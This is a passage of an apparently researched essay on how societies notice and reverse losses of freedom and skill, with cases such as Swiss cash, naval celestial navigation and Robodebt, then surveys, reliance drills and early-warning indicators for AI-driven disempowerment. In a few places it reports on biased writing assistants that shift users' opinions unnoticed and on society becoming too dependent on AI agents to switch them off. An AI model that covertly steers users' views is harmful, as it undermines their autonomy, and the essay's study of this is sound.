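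Switzerland acted while cash was still common. Bloomberg's *Switzerland Is About to Put Cash in Its Constitution, Polls Show* (2026) reports that debit cards overtook cash there only in 2024. On 8 March 2026 the Swiss voted on an initiative with the slogan "Cash is freedom" and on a milder text from the government. Bloomberg's *Swiss Put Cash Into Constitution to Guard Against Its Demise* (2026) reports that more than 73 per cent backed the government's text, while the initiative won 45.6 per cent and failed. The group behind the initiative, the Swiss Freedom Movement, hoped that cash would protect people from "permanent surveillance of our spending and activities", as quoted by Swissinfo.

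CashEssentials, a site that supports cash, quotes the Swiss finance minister on a survey in which 95 per cent of people wanted to keep cash, although more and more of them were paying electronically. These positions are consistent, because people can value an option they seldom use, as the people of Ithaca did with their railway. The Swiss could also vote on whether to keep cash, whereas the people of Ithaca had no vote on their railway.

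They secured less than their slogan suggested. The new text makes the franc the national currency and requires the central bank to guarantee the supply of cash. Ordinary law already did both, so the main effect is that a future parliament can't repeal these provisions without another popular vote. The text adds no duty to accept cash. The Swiss Confederation's existing *Federal Act on Currency and Payment Instruments* requires everyone to accept banknotes, but a shop can avoid this by telling customers in advance that it takes only cards. In *Federal Council adopts report on acceptance of cash in Switzerland*, the Swiss Federal Council warns against the widespread disappearance of cash but considers a stricter duty to accept it unnecessary.

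The Swiss vote doesn't stop shops from refusing cash, which is partly why cash became hard to use in Sweden. A central bank can supply as many notes as people ask for, but people will ask for fewer if they can't spend them. The vote is good evidence that a society can notice a possible loss in advance, but it will take some years to find out whether the Swiss remedy works.

### Navigation by the stars

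Celestial navigation means working out a ship's position from the angles of the sun, moon and stars. Its return to the US Navy is a rare example of an institution deliberately restoring a fallback it had given up, though it is more a professional skill than a personal freedom.

Accounts differ on when the US Naval Academy stopped teaching celestial navigation. *U.S. Navy Midshipmen Returning to the Sextant* (Laursen, 2015) dates the end of the courses to 1998, whereas the Navy's own account, *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015), gives 2006. The dates probably differ because the academy cut the full class first and dropped the rest later. The 1990s decision made national news and upset older navigators, according to the Associated Press' *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation*.

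The Navy had made the choice knowingly. Satellite navigation was quicker and more accurate, and trainee officers had much else to learn. It reversed the decision because the risks had changed. An enemy could jam satellite signals or attack a ship's computers, and an academy instructor whom Laursen quotes admitted that "there's no backup". A Navy spokeswoman told Ocean Navigator that training for ships' navigators resumed in 2011. The academy followed in summer 2015.

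The Navy could bring back celestial navigation quickly because the skill had survived. The academy still had a planetarium and a standard textbook in its fifteenth edition, and its sailing team used the stars to navigate in a race to Bermuda. Merchant ship officers still had to learn the method for their licences, and governments still published the yearly tables navigators need. The Coast Guard Academy had dropped the subject in 2005 and restored it three years later, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Instill fundamentals seamanship and navigation*. The Navy was therefore never close to the situation Park and colleagues worry about, in which a whole society has lost its last teachers.

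Racing sailors, merchant officers and publishers kept the skill alive for their own reasons, while the Navy did very little to preserve it. If they had all switched to satellites when the Navy did, anyone restoring the skill would have had to reconstruct the method from old books and learn it by trial and error.

The new teaching also covered much less than the old. Arneson describes three hours of classes on the basic principles, where there had once been a full course. Nearly 600 trainees also got some practice on summer voyages. That training is enough to know how the method works, but probably not enough to rely on it in bad weather with the electronics down. Officers who graduated between the old course and the new classes may have had no training at all. A subject list that showed only whether the academy taught celestial navigation would indicate a complete recovery.

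### Noticing and responding

People objected early in all these cases, but remedies came years later. The dates of the first warnings are approximate because people had usually complained before anyone recorded a complaint.

| Case | Early warning | First substantial remedy | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Staff complaints, early 2016 | Government drops averaging, November 2019 | Almost 4 years |
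| Facial recognition in Britain | Bridges goes to court, 2018 | Court of Appeal ruling, August 2020 | About 2 years |
| Cash in Sweden | Pensioners' petition, 2016 | Law on bank services, January 2021 | About 5 years |
| Cash in Switzerland | Campaigners submit their initiative, 2023 | Constitutional vote, March 2026 | About 3 years |
| Celestial navigation | Navigators object, late 1990s | Training for ships' navigators, 2011 | More than 10 years |

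This is evidence against the claim that people lose options without noticing. It suggests that the weak point is the response, because people who notice a loss usually can't reverse it, and those with the power to do so have reasons to wait. The Robodebt recipients already knew that the debts were wrong, so more awareness would have done little for them.

The reasons for waiting differed, though. Navy commanders and British ministers disagreed with the critics about whether the loss mattered, which they were entitled to do. In Sweden no single shop or bank could have kept cash in general use, so it wasn't clear who should handle the complaints until Parliament took them up. Robodebt is the worst case because officials hid what they knew. The lawyers were aware of the problem in 2014, but the Ombudsman and most of the Cabinet were not. The response seemed slow partly because officials had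 kept people with the power to act from learning about the problem.

Cases like these also can't show how often people notice a loss, because a loss that nobody notices produces no petition, lawsuit or public inquiry, and so can't become a case history. Suppose people lose 100 options and notice only 20 of the losses. A historian who studies those 20 will find that people noticed every time, just as if the other 80 losses had never happened. The cases can still show that the response is slow once somebody has noticed.

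One way to test this is to look for losses that came to light by some means other than complaints. When a payslip covered parts of two benefit fortnights, Australia's welfare agency used to spread the pay evenly across the days to estimate the earnings in each fortnight. In 2023 the Ombudsman reported that this practice, which loosely resembled Robodebt's averaging, had also been unlawful, and that the agency had followed it from at least 2003 until 2020. Robodebt provoked a public outcry within about 18 months, whereas this practice lasted some 17 years among the same sort of people. The errors in each payment were usually smaller, and no recipient could easily have spotted them. Similarly, the fall in the Polish doctors' detection rate was visible only in their combined records.

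The losses that people noticed all came with a visible event. Robodebt sent letters demanding money, Swedish shops put up signs, and the police in Cardiff parked a van in the street. If the police had connected the van's software to ordinary security cameras without telling anyone, Bridges might never have known. Even demands for money fail to reach many people. In Robodebt's pilot, about 60 per cent of recipients did not respond when the department tried to contact them, and some may not have understood what it was asking.

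AI can cause both sorts of loss. When a bank replaces its staff with a chatbot, customers find out the first time they ring, and Robodebt suggests that their main difficulty will be getting anyone to act. There is no such moment of discovery when a writing assistant shifts its users' opinions or a tool slowly weakens a skill. The case histories offer almost no reassurance about these losses, and the experiments in which people failed to notice a biased assistant are better evidence.

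People may also be more likely to notice that an option is gone if they remember having it. The navigators who protested had used a sextant, and the Swedish pensioners had paid in cash for most of their lives. A Swede born in 2010 has grown up with shops that refuse cash and would have much less reason to sign a petition.

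## Surveys: do experts and the public think society is prepared?

Surveys can reach people who have never complained, unlike petitions and lawsuits, which come from people who object. But surveys only collect opinions, and people can't report a loss of freedom they haven't noticed.

A society could be prepared for a loss of freedom in three senses. Its people may be aware of the danger, its researchers may be able to measure the loss, and somebody may be able to stop or reverse it. A society can have one of these without the others, as when Australian officials measured how unreliable income averaging was before Robodebt began, then went ahead anyway. No major survey has asked directly whether society is prepared in all three senses, so this section has to rely on surveys that asked narrower questions.

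### Public awareness

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults by the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation. Pew weights its panel to represent all American adults, and the margin of error is 1.6 percentage points. Only about 3 per cent of the people Pew originally approached took part in the survey, so the result also depends on how well the weighting corrects for those who did not.

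Americans are aware of AI and mostly uneasy about it. About 96 per cent had heard at least a little about it, and 48 per cent had heard a lot, up from 26 per cent in December 2022. Four in ten expected it to be bad for society over the next 20 years, while 16 per cent expected it to be good. About 63 per cent thought AI was advancing too quickly, and 2 per cent too slowly.

Americans have become more uneasy about AI as it has spread. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that 37 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in 2021, rising to half by June 2025. Concern was lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed, so the American figures don't represent the world as a whole.

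Survey results also depend on how the question is asked. *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, a pollster's article from the Foundation for American Innovation, reports that voters were almost evenly divided: 42 per cent expected AI to be more helpful and 39 per cent more harmful. Pew let people answer that the effects would be equally good and bad, and 31 per cent did. Offering that option can change the balance between the other answers.

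The survey questions closest to personal freedom are about control. Pew's *AI in Americans' lives* found that a majority felt they had little or no control over the use of AI in their lives. A news report on the findings, *Pew research Americans want AI out of their personal lives*, gives the figure as 57 per cent and says 61 per cent wanted more control. These figures imply that between 18 and 57 per cent of Americans both felt they had little or no control and wanted more.

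People can lack control over how AI is used without losing freedom. A customer can't decide whether her bank uses AI to detect stolen cards, but she had no say in how it detected them before either. She has more reason to object if the bank uses AI to refuse her a loan and nobody there can explain why. Pew's question about control over AI covers both cases.

### Whether worry counts against unawareness

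These results are hard to reconcile with Langdon Winner's picture of people sleepwalking into new ways of life. Most Americans think AI is moving too fast, and they came to think so while AI was still spreading. The surveys refute the claim that people are unaware, if "unaware" means having no idea that AI could harm them.

But the claim is that people fail to notice particular losses in time, and a person can worry about AI in general without noticing how it affects them. Someone who fears for her job and her private data might let an assistant finish her sentences every day without noticing any change in her opinions. Pew asked about harm to society but not what kind of harm people had in mind. Privacy is probably a large part of the worry, since 71 per cent said that AI would make their personal data less secure.

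People are also much more positive about their own use of AI. In Gottfried and colleagues' survey, 61 per cent of chatbot users said chatbots helped their productivity and 9 per cent said chatbots hurt it. Similarly, 58 per cent said chatbots made them better informed and 10 per cent said less informed. Views on creativity were more divided, with 43 per cent reporting help and 22 per cent harm.

These users may well be right, but Pew did not ask its respondents what they could still do without a chatbot. The programmers in METR's first experiment were just as sure that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Some people also don't know when they are using AI. One adult in ten was unsure whether they had ever read an AI summary at the top of search results.

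Adults under 30 use AI more than older people do, but they were also more likely to expect it to harm both society and themselves. In Pew's earlier research, 57 per cent of them were highly concerned that AI would erode people's abilities, compared with 46 per cent of people over 65. This is evidence against the idea that people quickly get used to AI as they use it, though young people may also worry more because they have longer careers ahead of them.

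It is unclear whether worrying about AI helps people notice a loss of freedom. Beck and colleagues found that people who were sceptical of AI caught more of its errors than people who liked it. But warning people about a biased writing assistant did not stop it from changing their opinions. A worried person may check a figure for errors but see no reason to check an opinion that feels like their own.

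### What experts expect

Elon University in North Carolina invited more than 4,000 experts to answer questions about life with AI, and 386 answered at least one between 26 December 2025 and 12 February 2026. They included technologists, academics, consultants and policy specialists. Anderson and Rainie (2026) report in *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* that 82 per cent expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life and major institutions within ten years, and another 13 per cent expected this in 10 to 20 years.

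Anderson and Rainie make clear that the sample was not random, so these percentages describe the people who replied, not experts in general. People who expect great changes from AI are probably keener to write about them. Suppose the 4,000 people invited were evenly divided on whether AI's role would grow so much within ten years. If 14 per cent of those who expected this replied, but only 3 per cent of the others did, about 82 per cent of the replies would still predict it.

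Fifty-six per cent of the experts said AI would by then "influence, guide or control" "most" or "nearly all" of people's activities and decisions. The wording combines very different things. A navigation app influences a driver who can still take another road, while a rota program may control a courier's whole day. The 56 per cent could therefore include experts who expected AI to influence people but not control them.

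The survey question closest to preparedness was how resilient most people would be in adjusting to AI's role. About 45 per cent of the experts answered "a little" or "not at all", and 53 per cent answered "somewhat" or "very". But the experts may have understood "resilient" differently, because people can adjust to a loss by ceasing to mind it. If a man happily lets an assistant choose his insurance, holidays and news, one expert might call him resilient because he has adapted well, while another might say he isn't because he gave up his choices without a struggle.

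Anderson and Rainie note that many of the experts' essays predicted that people would accept AI's influence passively and so feel no need to be resilient. One contributor, the ethicist Evelyne Tauchnitz, distinguishes coping with change from keeping the ability to shape it, and warns that too much coping can weaken people's will to act. About a third of the experts expected most people to be more satisfied than dissatisfied with AI's influence over their lives, a third expected the opposite, and a third expected an even mixture.

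The essays differ on why people would accept so much. A law professor expected most people not to realise that AI was affecting them, and called inertia "the most powerful force in human affairs". John Laudun, who studies computer models of language, thought ordinary people were giving in to pressure from the job market. If Laudun is right, they know what is happening but can't refuse without hurting their job prospects. That is closer to Illich's radical monopoly than to unawareness. The technology policy writer Adam Thierer expected people to cope as they had with earlier technologies, and to benefit greatly.

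Experts had such worries before chatbots became popular. In the summer of 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, Elon and Pew asked 540 experts whether technology in 2035 would let people easily control most of the decisions it helped them make. Of these, 56 per cent said it would not and 44 per cent said it would. The newer canvassing also has a figure of 56 per cent, but this is a coincidence. It asked about influence rather than control, so the two results can't show whether experts have become more pessimistic.

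### Measuring the loss

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions over several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons, so they can change their minds. The experts compared 24 risks over the following five years. One was "loss of human agency and autonomy", in which people delegate key decisions to AI or AI makes decisions that reduce human control. Experts rated the severity of only the risks they knew about, and 127 claimed expertise in this one.

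Loss of agency was not among the five risks that the experts rated most severe on average. Those five, which included weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous AI capabilities and the centralisation of power, scored between 3.44 and 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from loss of agency by 2030 at between 5 and 10 per cent, even if governments and companies made practical, cost-effective efforts to prevent one. When all 272 experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, loss of agency was again outside the top five.

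A catastrophe in this study could mean more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or comparable harm to rights, privacy or democracy. A loss of $100 billion is about $12 for each person in the world, so some experts may have had a much less severe event in mind than others did. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent. They also warn that specialists tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried.

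The scale may nevertheless understate a gradual loss of freedom. It covers ten kinds of harm, including injury, financial loss, and damage to civil rights and privacy, but has no category for lost skills or dependence on a system. If someone could no longer understand an insurance policy without an AI assistant, that would hardly affect the score. One expert on loss of agency based part of their estimate on financial losses, and another on suicides linked to chatbots, neither of which measures how much control people have over their lives.

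The related risk of overreliance came 20th of the 24 risks by severity but 8th when experts chose their main concerns. Saeri and colleagues think the experts may have been considering harms that the severity scale doesn't capture, though some may have picked risks that were in the news.

The scores also cover only the five years to 2030. One expert thought that loss of agency would be "highly neglected" until then, even though the best opportunities to prevent the worst outcomes might all fall within that period. The expert expected society to depend on AI agents too heavily by 2030 to switch them off and find out what had gone wrong. If so, action before 2030 could be urgent even if the score for harm by that date is low.

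Better surveys would not fix the underlying lack of evidence. Bengio and colleagues write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy, little long-term data, and no method for detecting society-wide effects. Without a common definition, one study can count a lost skill as harm while another, like the analysis of Claude conversations, leaves it out.

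Effects across society are difficult to detect because most studies compare people who use AI with people who don't. Suppose half of a town's residents start banking through an AI assistant, and the last bank branch closes. People who never used the assistant lose the branch too, so comparing them with users would show no difference. Researchers would need to compare the town with others that kept their branches, or with its own past. They would also need branch counts from before anyone thought the number mattered.

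### Who could act

Saeri and colleagues also asked who was vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for dealing with it. On scales from 1 to 5, AI users and other affected members of the public usually scored 4 or 5 for vulnerability. They scored only 2 or 3 for responsibility, while the developers of general-purpose AI and the governments, regulators and other bodies that govern it scored 4 or 5.

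This gap is normal for a dangerous technology. Plane passengers are the people most at risk, but nobody expects them to inspect the engines. MIT's summary of the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, explains that other industries address the gap with compulsory standards, enforcement and legal liability, and that for AI these "are nascent or absent". Competition also discourages developers from slowing down to make their products safer.

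The comparison with flying fits loss of agency less well, because people contribute to that loss through their own choices. One expert in the study held users primarily responsible, since they decide what to delegate. Another blamed developers, whose designs determine how much people can decide for themselves. The first expert seems right about the man who lets Claude write his messages, since he can stop at any time, and the second seems right about the courier, who didn't choose the app that manages her.

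The public has little confidence in either of the groups the experts held responsible. In February 2026, 67 per cent of Americans had little or no confidence in their government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 per cent had little or none in companies to develop it responsibly. But the figure for government is a poor measure of what the state can do. Between 2024 and 2026, distrust fell from 70 to 61 per cent among Republicans and rose from 54 to 74 per cent among Democrats. The most obvious explanation is that a Republican president replaced a Democratic one.

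The number of people who still manage without AI is a more practical sign of whether a society could change course. About half of American adults did not use chatbots in February 2026, and two-thirds of them thought they were unlikely to start within a year. These non-users may be keeping older methods alive for their own reasons, as merchant officers did with navigation by the stars. But about three-quarters of people aged 65 and over were non-users, compared with roughly four in ten or fewer of those under 50, so the number of non-users will probably shrink as older people die, even if nobody changes their habits.

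## What early warning would require

Counting the people who use AI is fairly easy, but the count doesn't show whether AI has made them more or less free. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on an online forum, gives the example of programming. If every programmer had AI write all their code, they might have lost control of their work, or they might be building things they could never have built before. The rate of use would be 100 per cent in both cases, and many people would take it as good news.

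The post suggests interviewing people about how they use AI and checking whether they can predict what a system will do. An artist who can produce the picture they had in mind has more control than someone who types prompts until a good picture appears.

*Tracking AI Influence*, a website that gathers indicators and news about gradual disempowerment, is an early attempt at regular monitoring. It tracks AI's influence over the economy, culture and society, which can grow without people losing freedom. If AI wrote twice as many letters to a town council this year as last year, the extra letters could come from residents who can no longer write their own, or from residents who never could. Kulveit and colleagues consider it an open problem to distinguish AI that displaces people from AI that adds to what they can do.

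Counting what people can obtain would also miss some losses. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, a 2025 paper on AI assistants, points out that an outcome can remain possible even when a person can no longer bring it about through their own actions. For example, a tenant may still get her boiler repaired, but only if her assistant and the landlord's software both approve the repair. Indicators of freedom therefore have to measure what people can do themselves.

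### Indicators and how they mislead

The most direct indicator is how well people perform without AI. A statistics office could pay a random sample of people each year to do ordinary tasks unaided, such as comparing two insurance policies. People who are out of practice may do badly at first but recover within a week, so the office should retest some participants after they practice. Low scores matter most for skills that people need when the AI fails or when they have to check its work.

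Benjamin Boudreaux told RAND that he would watch how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision an AI system handles. Software can easily log all three, but the override rate is hard to interpret. Suppose two clerks each review 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and each overrides 100, a rate of 10 per cent. One clerk catches all the mistakes, while the other overrides at random and so catches about 10 mistakes and rejects about 90 good recommendations. If a better AI system made only 20 mistakes, the first clerk's rate would fall to 2 per cent even if he were just as vigilant. Someone independent would have to check a sample of the decisions to find out whether the clerks were right.

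How quickly people approve recommendations may give an earlier sign. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) studied 42 staff at a North American hospital group during its first year of using an AI system that drafts radiation treatment plans for cancer patients. The system was a success by the usual measures, since planning took 15 per cent less time and staff felt more confident. But after a few months, some said their intuition was "rusting" and they approved plans too quickly. One decided to treat three instant approvals in a row as a signal to review a case without AI.

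This evidence comes mainly from interviews, workshops and sessions in which staff thought aloud as they worked, so it can't show how much skill they lost. But it does show that people can sense a change while performance figures are still improving. Quick approval is also ambiguous, because an expert may need only a few seconds for an easy case.

Researchers could measure how hard it is to refuse or leave an AI system by paying people to do it and recording the hours and fees. One participant might move her records from one assistant to another, and another might try to rent a flat without using an assistant. The results could understate the difficulty if the participants are unusually good with paperwork. Leaving may also be easy but pointless, as when a courier resigns and finds the same software at the next firm.

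To find the share of essential services with a working fallback, an authority could list services such as banking, medical appointments and benefits, and send someone to use each one without a phone or an account. A list of official alternatives would not be enough, because some may not work in practice. Even a successful visit may not show whether the fallback could cope if the main service failed. A bank branch that serves 100 people a day could pass the test, but if the app failed and 5,000 customers needed cash, the branch could serve only one in fifty of them that day.

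The success rate of appeals is easy to obtain but can mislead. Suppose a benefits agency makes 100,000 automated decisions, 5,000 of them wrong. A thousand people appeal, and 600 win because the agency had made a mistake. The agency has corrected only 12 per cent of its mistakes, even though 60 per cent of appeals succeeded. A low success rate could mean either that the decisions were good or that the reviewers upheld every decision. To estimate the error rate, an auditor would need to re-examine a random sample of all the decisions, including those that nobody appealed.

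Boudreaux also worries about a point at which AI has shaped every option people see. A browser extension could record what share of the jobs, products or news stories on a person's screen an AI system had selected, but a high share may do no harm if the system chooses well, and search engines and online shops ranked nearly everything people saw online long before chatbots. A better test would show some users the full range of options. If an assistant normally presents three of forty insurers, researchers could show a random group of its users all forty and count how many pick one the assistant had left out. They would also have to check whether those people were happier with their choice a year later, because some may have chosen badly when faced with so many options.

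### Reliance drills

An organisation can test whether its staff check an AI system's work by secretly making the system worse and seeing whether staff reject its bad advice. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange et al., 2024) calls this a reliance drill and compares it to the fake scam emails that companies send to their own employees. The paper defines people as over-reliant when they try to follow AI advice on a problem that they would solve better alone.

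Hunter and colleagues set out five steps for testing whether people notice AI mistakes. Investigators decide what sort of mistake to introduce, assess the danger, run the drill, check for harm afterwards and help those who failed. In their medical example, doctors use AI to draft emails to patients, and about one draft in a thousand contains a small but important error planted for the drill. If a doctor tries to send that draft, the email system blocks it and shows a warning. A hospital where many doctors fail might offer training. In nuclear command, where a false report could be catastrophic, they would allow drills only in a separate training environment.

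Planting one error in every thousand drafts gives too few results to judge an individual doctor. A doctor who handles 4,000 drafts a year would see four planted errors. One who catches only half of them on average would still have a 6 per cent chance of catching all four, while one who catches nine in ten would have a 34 per cent chance of missing at least one. Across 500 doctors, however, the hospital would have 2,000 results a year, enough to detect a drop of a few percentage points in the share of errors caught.

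The drills could make staff anxious about being tricked, or lead them to reject good advice or switch to an AI system that their employer doesn't monitor. Hunter and colleagues propose a trial with about 150 medical students, divided into groups with no AI, with AI, and with AI plus one or two drills. It would test whether the drills reduce over-reliance and whether they make people too suspicious. The paper reports no results from the trial.

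The definition of over-reliance also leaves out the most serious kind of dependence. A doctor who has forgotten how to diagnose a condition isn't over-reliant by this definition when she follows the system's bad advice, because she would do no better alone. As people's skills decline and AI improves, over-reliance in this sense could become rarer. An organisation that ran drills would still need to test what its staff can do without AI.

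A comment on the forum post adds that a drill catches only the mistakes its designers thought of. Drills also miss organisational failures, such as when an employee spots an error but stays silent for fear of liability, or reports it to a manager who does nothing for months.

### Statistical signs of a tipping point

If skills or services can collapse suddenly, as some mathematical models predict, a slow decline in these indicators might give little warning. Ecologists have the same problem with lakes, which can turn from clear to murky after a small increase in the nutrients that feed algae. *Time scale of resilience loss* explains that the amount of nutrients that triggers this change is hard to estimate because it varies between ecosystems and over time. Researchers therefore look for changes in behaviour that many systems show near a tipping point.

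The main warning sign is slower recovery from small disturbances, known as critical slowing down. A canoe that is close to capsizing takes longer to right itself after a wobble. Recovery time is 1/|λ|, where λ is the rate at which a small disturbance fades. As a tipping point of this kind gets closer, λ approaches zero.

Slower recovery also makes measurements more variable, because one disturbance has not faded before the next arrives. Suppose researchers measure a group's unaided performance every week. Random shocks with variance σ² push it up or down, and a fraction φ of each week's deviation remains a week later. The variance of performance is then

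σ² / (1 − φ²).

If half of each deviation remains after a week, the variance is 1.33σ². If nine-tenths remains, it is 5.26σ², about four times as large, even though the shocks are the same size.

Such signs have worked in at least one experiment. Researchers led by Michael Pace, an environmental scientist at the University of Virginia, gradually added nutrients to two lakes and left a third alone. Warning signs appeared more than two weeks before an algal bloom. The researchers then stopped adding nutrients to one lake, and its algae soon declined, while a large bloom formed in the other, which they kept enriching. The researchers knew that the nutrients were the cause, watched closely and could stop adding them at once.

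Ordinary monitoring has been less successful. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, examined long-term records of plant and animal plankton from nine lakes. They found only four shifts that met their criteria for a tipping point, and most of the warning signs predicted change no better than chance. They suggest that ecologists look for methods that do not assume a tipping point.

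Early warning is likely to be harder for AI than for a lake. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, report that researchers need at least 30 to 50 observations for each estimate of variance, and many such estimates to find a trend. The PISA tests of school pupils are held every three or four years, so a single estimate would need about a century of results. Weekly tests would produce enough data within a few years, but companies release new AI models so often that each stretch of data would cover several systems. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes warn that even a change of measuring instrument can create a false trend. More frequent breakdowns of an AI system could also create one, by making people's performance vary more even if they are no closer to a collapse.

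Some abrupt changes come with no such warning. A single large shock can push a system into a new state, as when an employer dismisses all its human translators in one afternoon. Conditions can also change too fast for a system to adapt. Schools might adjust to a much better chatbot every ten years but not to one every six months. And if people's abilities decline steadily, with no tipping point, there may be no slowing down to detect, though an ordinary graph of their unaided performance would show the loss.

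### Shifting baselines

Even an accurate graph is of little use if it starts too late. In 1995 the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly described "shifting baseline syndrome," in which each generation of fisheries scientists took the fish stocks at the start of its career as normal and measured losses from there. Stocks could therefore shrink enormously over a century while each generation saw only part of the decline.

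Public services could disappear in the same way. Suppose a country has 1,000 staffed counters and a fifth of the remaining ones close each decade. Officials working in the first decade see 200 close, and those working in the fourth see 102 of 512 close. Each group reports that a fifth of the counters have gone, which may sound tolerable, but after four decades only 410 of the original 1,000 remain.

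*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a mathematical paper about advice from AI, defines a person's loss as the gap between what they could have attained at the start and what they attain in the end. Nobody can calculate this gap without knowing the starting point. The Polish study of colonoscopies was possible only because the centres had records from before they introduced AI. Similar records for everyday life would include how well people write an official letter unaided, how long it takes to change banks, and which services still have an in-person counter.

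The best time to measure what people can do without AI is while many still manage without it, and METR already has trouble finding programmers who will work without it. A later study could still recruit people who don't use AI, but they might be too old or too unusual to represent what most people could once do.

Even with a baseline, people would still have to decide what is worth keeping. Many bank branches had already closed by 2026 for reasons unrelated to chatbots, so a record that began then would make that earlier loss look normal. People also forget the past's faults, so a useful record would include how long customers queued at the counter and how many gave up. Later generations could then judge whether they have lost anything they would want back.

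### The time left to act

A warning is early only if people still have time to use it. Suppose a fallback will become unrecoverable in eight years, when the last staff who can run it retire. If researchers need three years to detect the decline and a parliament needs four to pass a law, one year is left to carry the law out. If AI halves the eight years to four, detection and legislation still take seven, so the law arrives three years too late. Faster detection alone would not be enough, because even if researchers noticed the decline in one year, the law would still arrive a year too late.

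Four years is not unusually slow, since Australia took almost that long to stop Robodebt's income averaging after a staff member complained. The time available also depends on how quickly people can change whatever is causing the loss. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Turning back from the brink* (2010) describes a model of a fishery in which the warning signs rose sharply only once a collapse had begun. Managers could still prevent the collapse if they could act on the cause at once, by reducing fishing, but the warning usually came too late if they could act only gradually, for example by restoring shoreline habitat. An employer can switch off an AI tool in a day, but training people to do the work again may take years.

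Reinette Biggs and her two colleagues, who built the model, recommend working out in advance the level at which managers should act. A parliament could do the same by passing a law now to stop closing counters temporarily once fewer than, say, 80 per cent of districts have one. In the faster version of the example, the pause would begin in the third year, with a year to spare. But a cautious limit will sometimes keep counters open that hardly anyone needs. A later parliament could also repeal the law just before the pause began, though it would have to do so publicly.

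### Who would measure, and with whose data

Moon and Boudreaux draw four recommendations from RAND's model of group decisions. They want researchers, who already test what AI systems can do, to test how the systems affect human decision-making too. Policymakers should consider a minimum human presence in high-stakes decisions, such as those about military action and critical infrastructure. Organisations and governments should track over the years how many of the group members who can settle a decision are human. Organisations should also assess whether they could return decisions to people, which would require keeping the necessary expertise. Moon and Boudreaux suggest that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an American government agency, could add the make-up of decision-making groups to its measures of AI risk.

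These recommendations would help reveal when people lose their say in group decisions, but an individual can lose options even when people make every decision. For example, a human council can vote to close the last service counter in town. An institution could also easily meet a requirement for human presence by having an official approve whatever the software proposes, so a regulator would still need reliance drills or independent checks.

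Companies hold much of the relevant data. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users were moderately vulnerable in about 4 per cent of the conversations that people had rated in November 2025, a marked increase over the year. Only a company with access to its users' conversations can produce such a figure, and it may not want to publish a bad one. A regulator could require companies to run a standard test and let outside auditors check it, but a person or a program would still have to read users' private conversations, including those about their marriages and health.

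Monitoring could reduce the freedom it is meant to protect. A log of how long each employee takes to approve an AI's recommendation can show when employees have become less vigilant, but a manager could also use it to punish slow workers. If the manager set a target for overrides instead, staff could meet it by rejecting good advice. A government that recorded which citizens could no longer manage without AI would know whom it could most easily pressure, a power Philip Pettit would count as domination.

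The hospital staff Ehsan and colleagues studied had some protection against this. The researchers added a record, visible only to clinicians, of who had changed a treatment plan and why. Clinicians could hide their names, and the hospital kept the record separate from its measures of their performance. Some staff later used the record as evidence that the hospital needed two physicists on each shift.

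Tests of unaided skill could rely on paid volunteers, who would see their own results while the public sees only averages. Volunteers may be more confident than other people, so the averages would probably be too high, but compulsory tests would impose heavily on people who had only used a popular tool. Investigators can mostly check fallbacks, appeals and the difficulty of leaving by examining institutions rather than individuals. For example, an inspector can find out whether a bank lets people open an account without a phone by trying to open one, without learning anything about the bank's customers.

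## What reversal would require

After an inspector finds that a bank no longer serves people without a phone, somebody still has to reopen a counter, train staff for it and persuade customers to come back. How hard this is depends on what else has changed since the last counter closed, and on whether anyone planned for a possible return.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British researcher David Collingridge argued that attempts to control a technology tend to come either too early or too late. At first, people can easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

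Croy (1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 a government could have changed the design and use of cars without much trouble, but nobody could have predicted their effects on the air or social life. Decades later anyone could see these effects, but few could do much about them. Personal agents such as Dots and Muse were probably in a similar position to the early car when they appeared in 2026. Most of their users could still have given them up easily, and nobody knew what effects ten years of use would have.

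Collingridge thought prediction was hopeless early in a technology's development, so he advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and then fix it at little expense. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, describe related strategies from his work, such as keeping several technical options available and relying on many small units rather than a few large ones. A health service could follow this advice by buying AI systems from three suppliers and keeping some clinics running without AI.

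Croy objects that this flexibility costs money and that nobody can tell early on how much to buy. In 1908, for example, no one could have budgeted for monitoring exhaust fumes without knowing they would matter. He adds that every decision opens some options and closes others, so advice to keep options open is useless unless people can tell which ones they will want. He proposes, more modestly, that when people develop several versions of a technology, at least some should be easy to correct.

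Croy also points out that ignorance is rarely complete. People could forecast the effects of the electric car in 1990 much better than those of the petrol car in 1908, because by then they had decades of experience with cars. Some past experience applies to AI too. Ithaca's railway and Sweden's cash have already shown that people can lose a service they value but seldom use, so a government can know that such services need watching without predicting every effect of AI.

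### What makes a loss permanent

How to restore a lost option depends on what prevents its return. The necessary skills may have vanished, the infrastructure may have been dismantled, or laws and contracts may block it. People may also have stopped wanting it, or those with the power to restore it may benefit from its absence.

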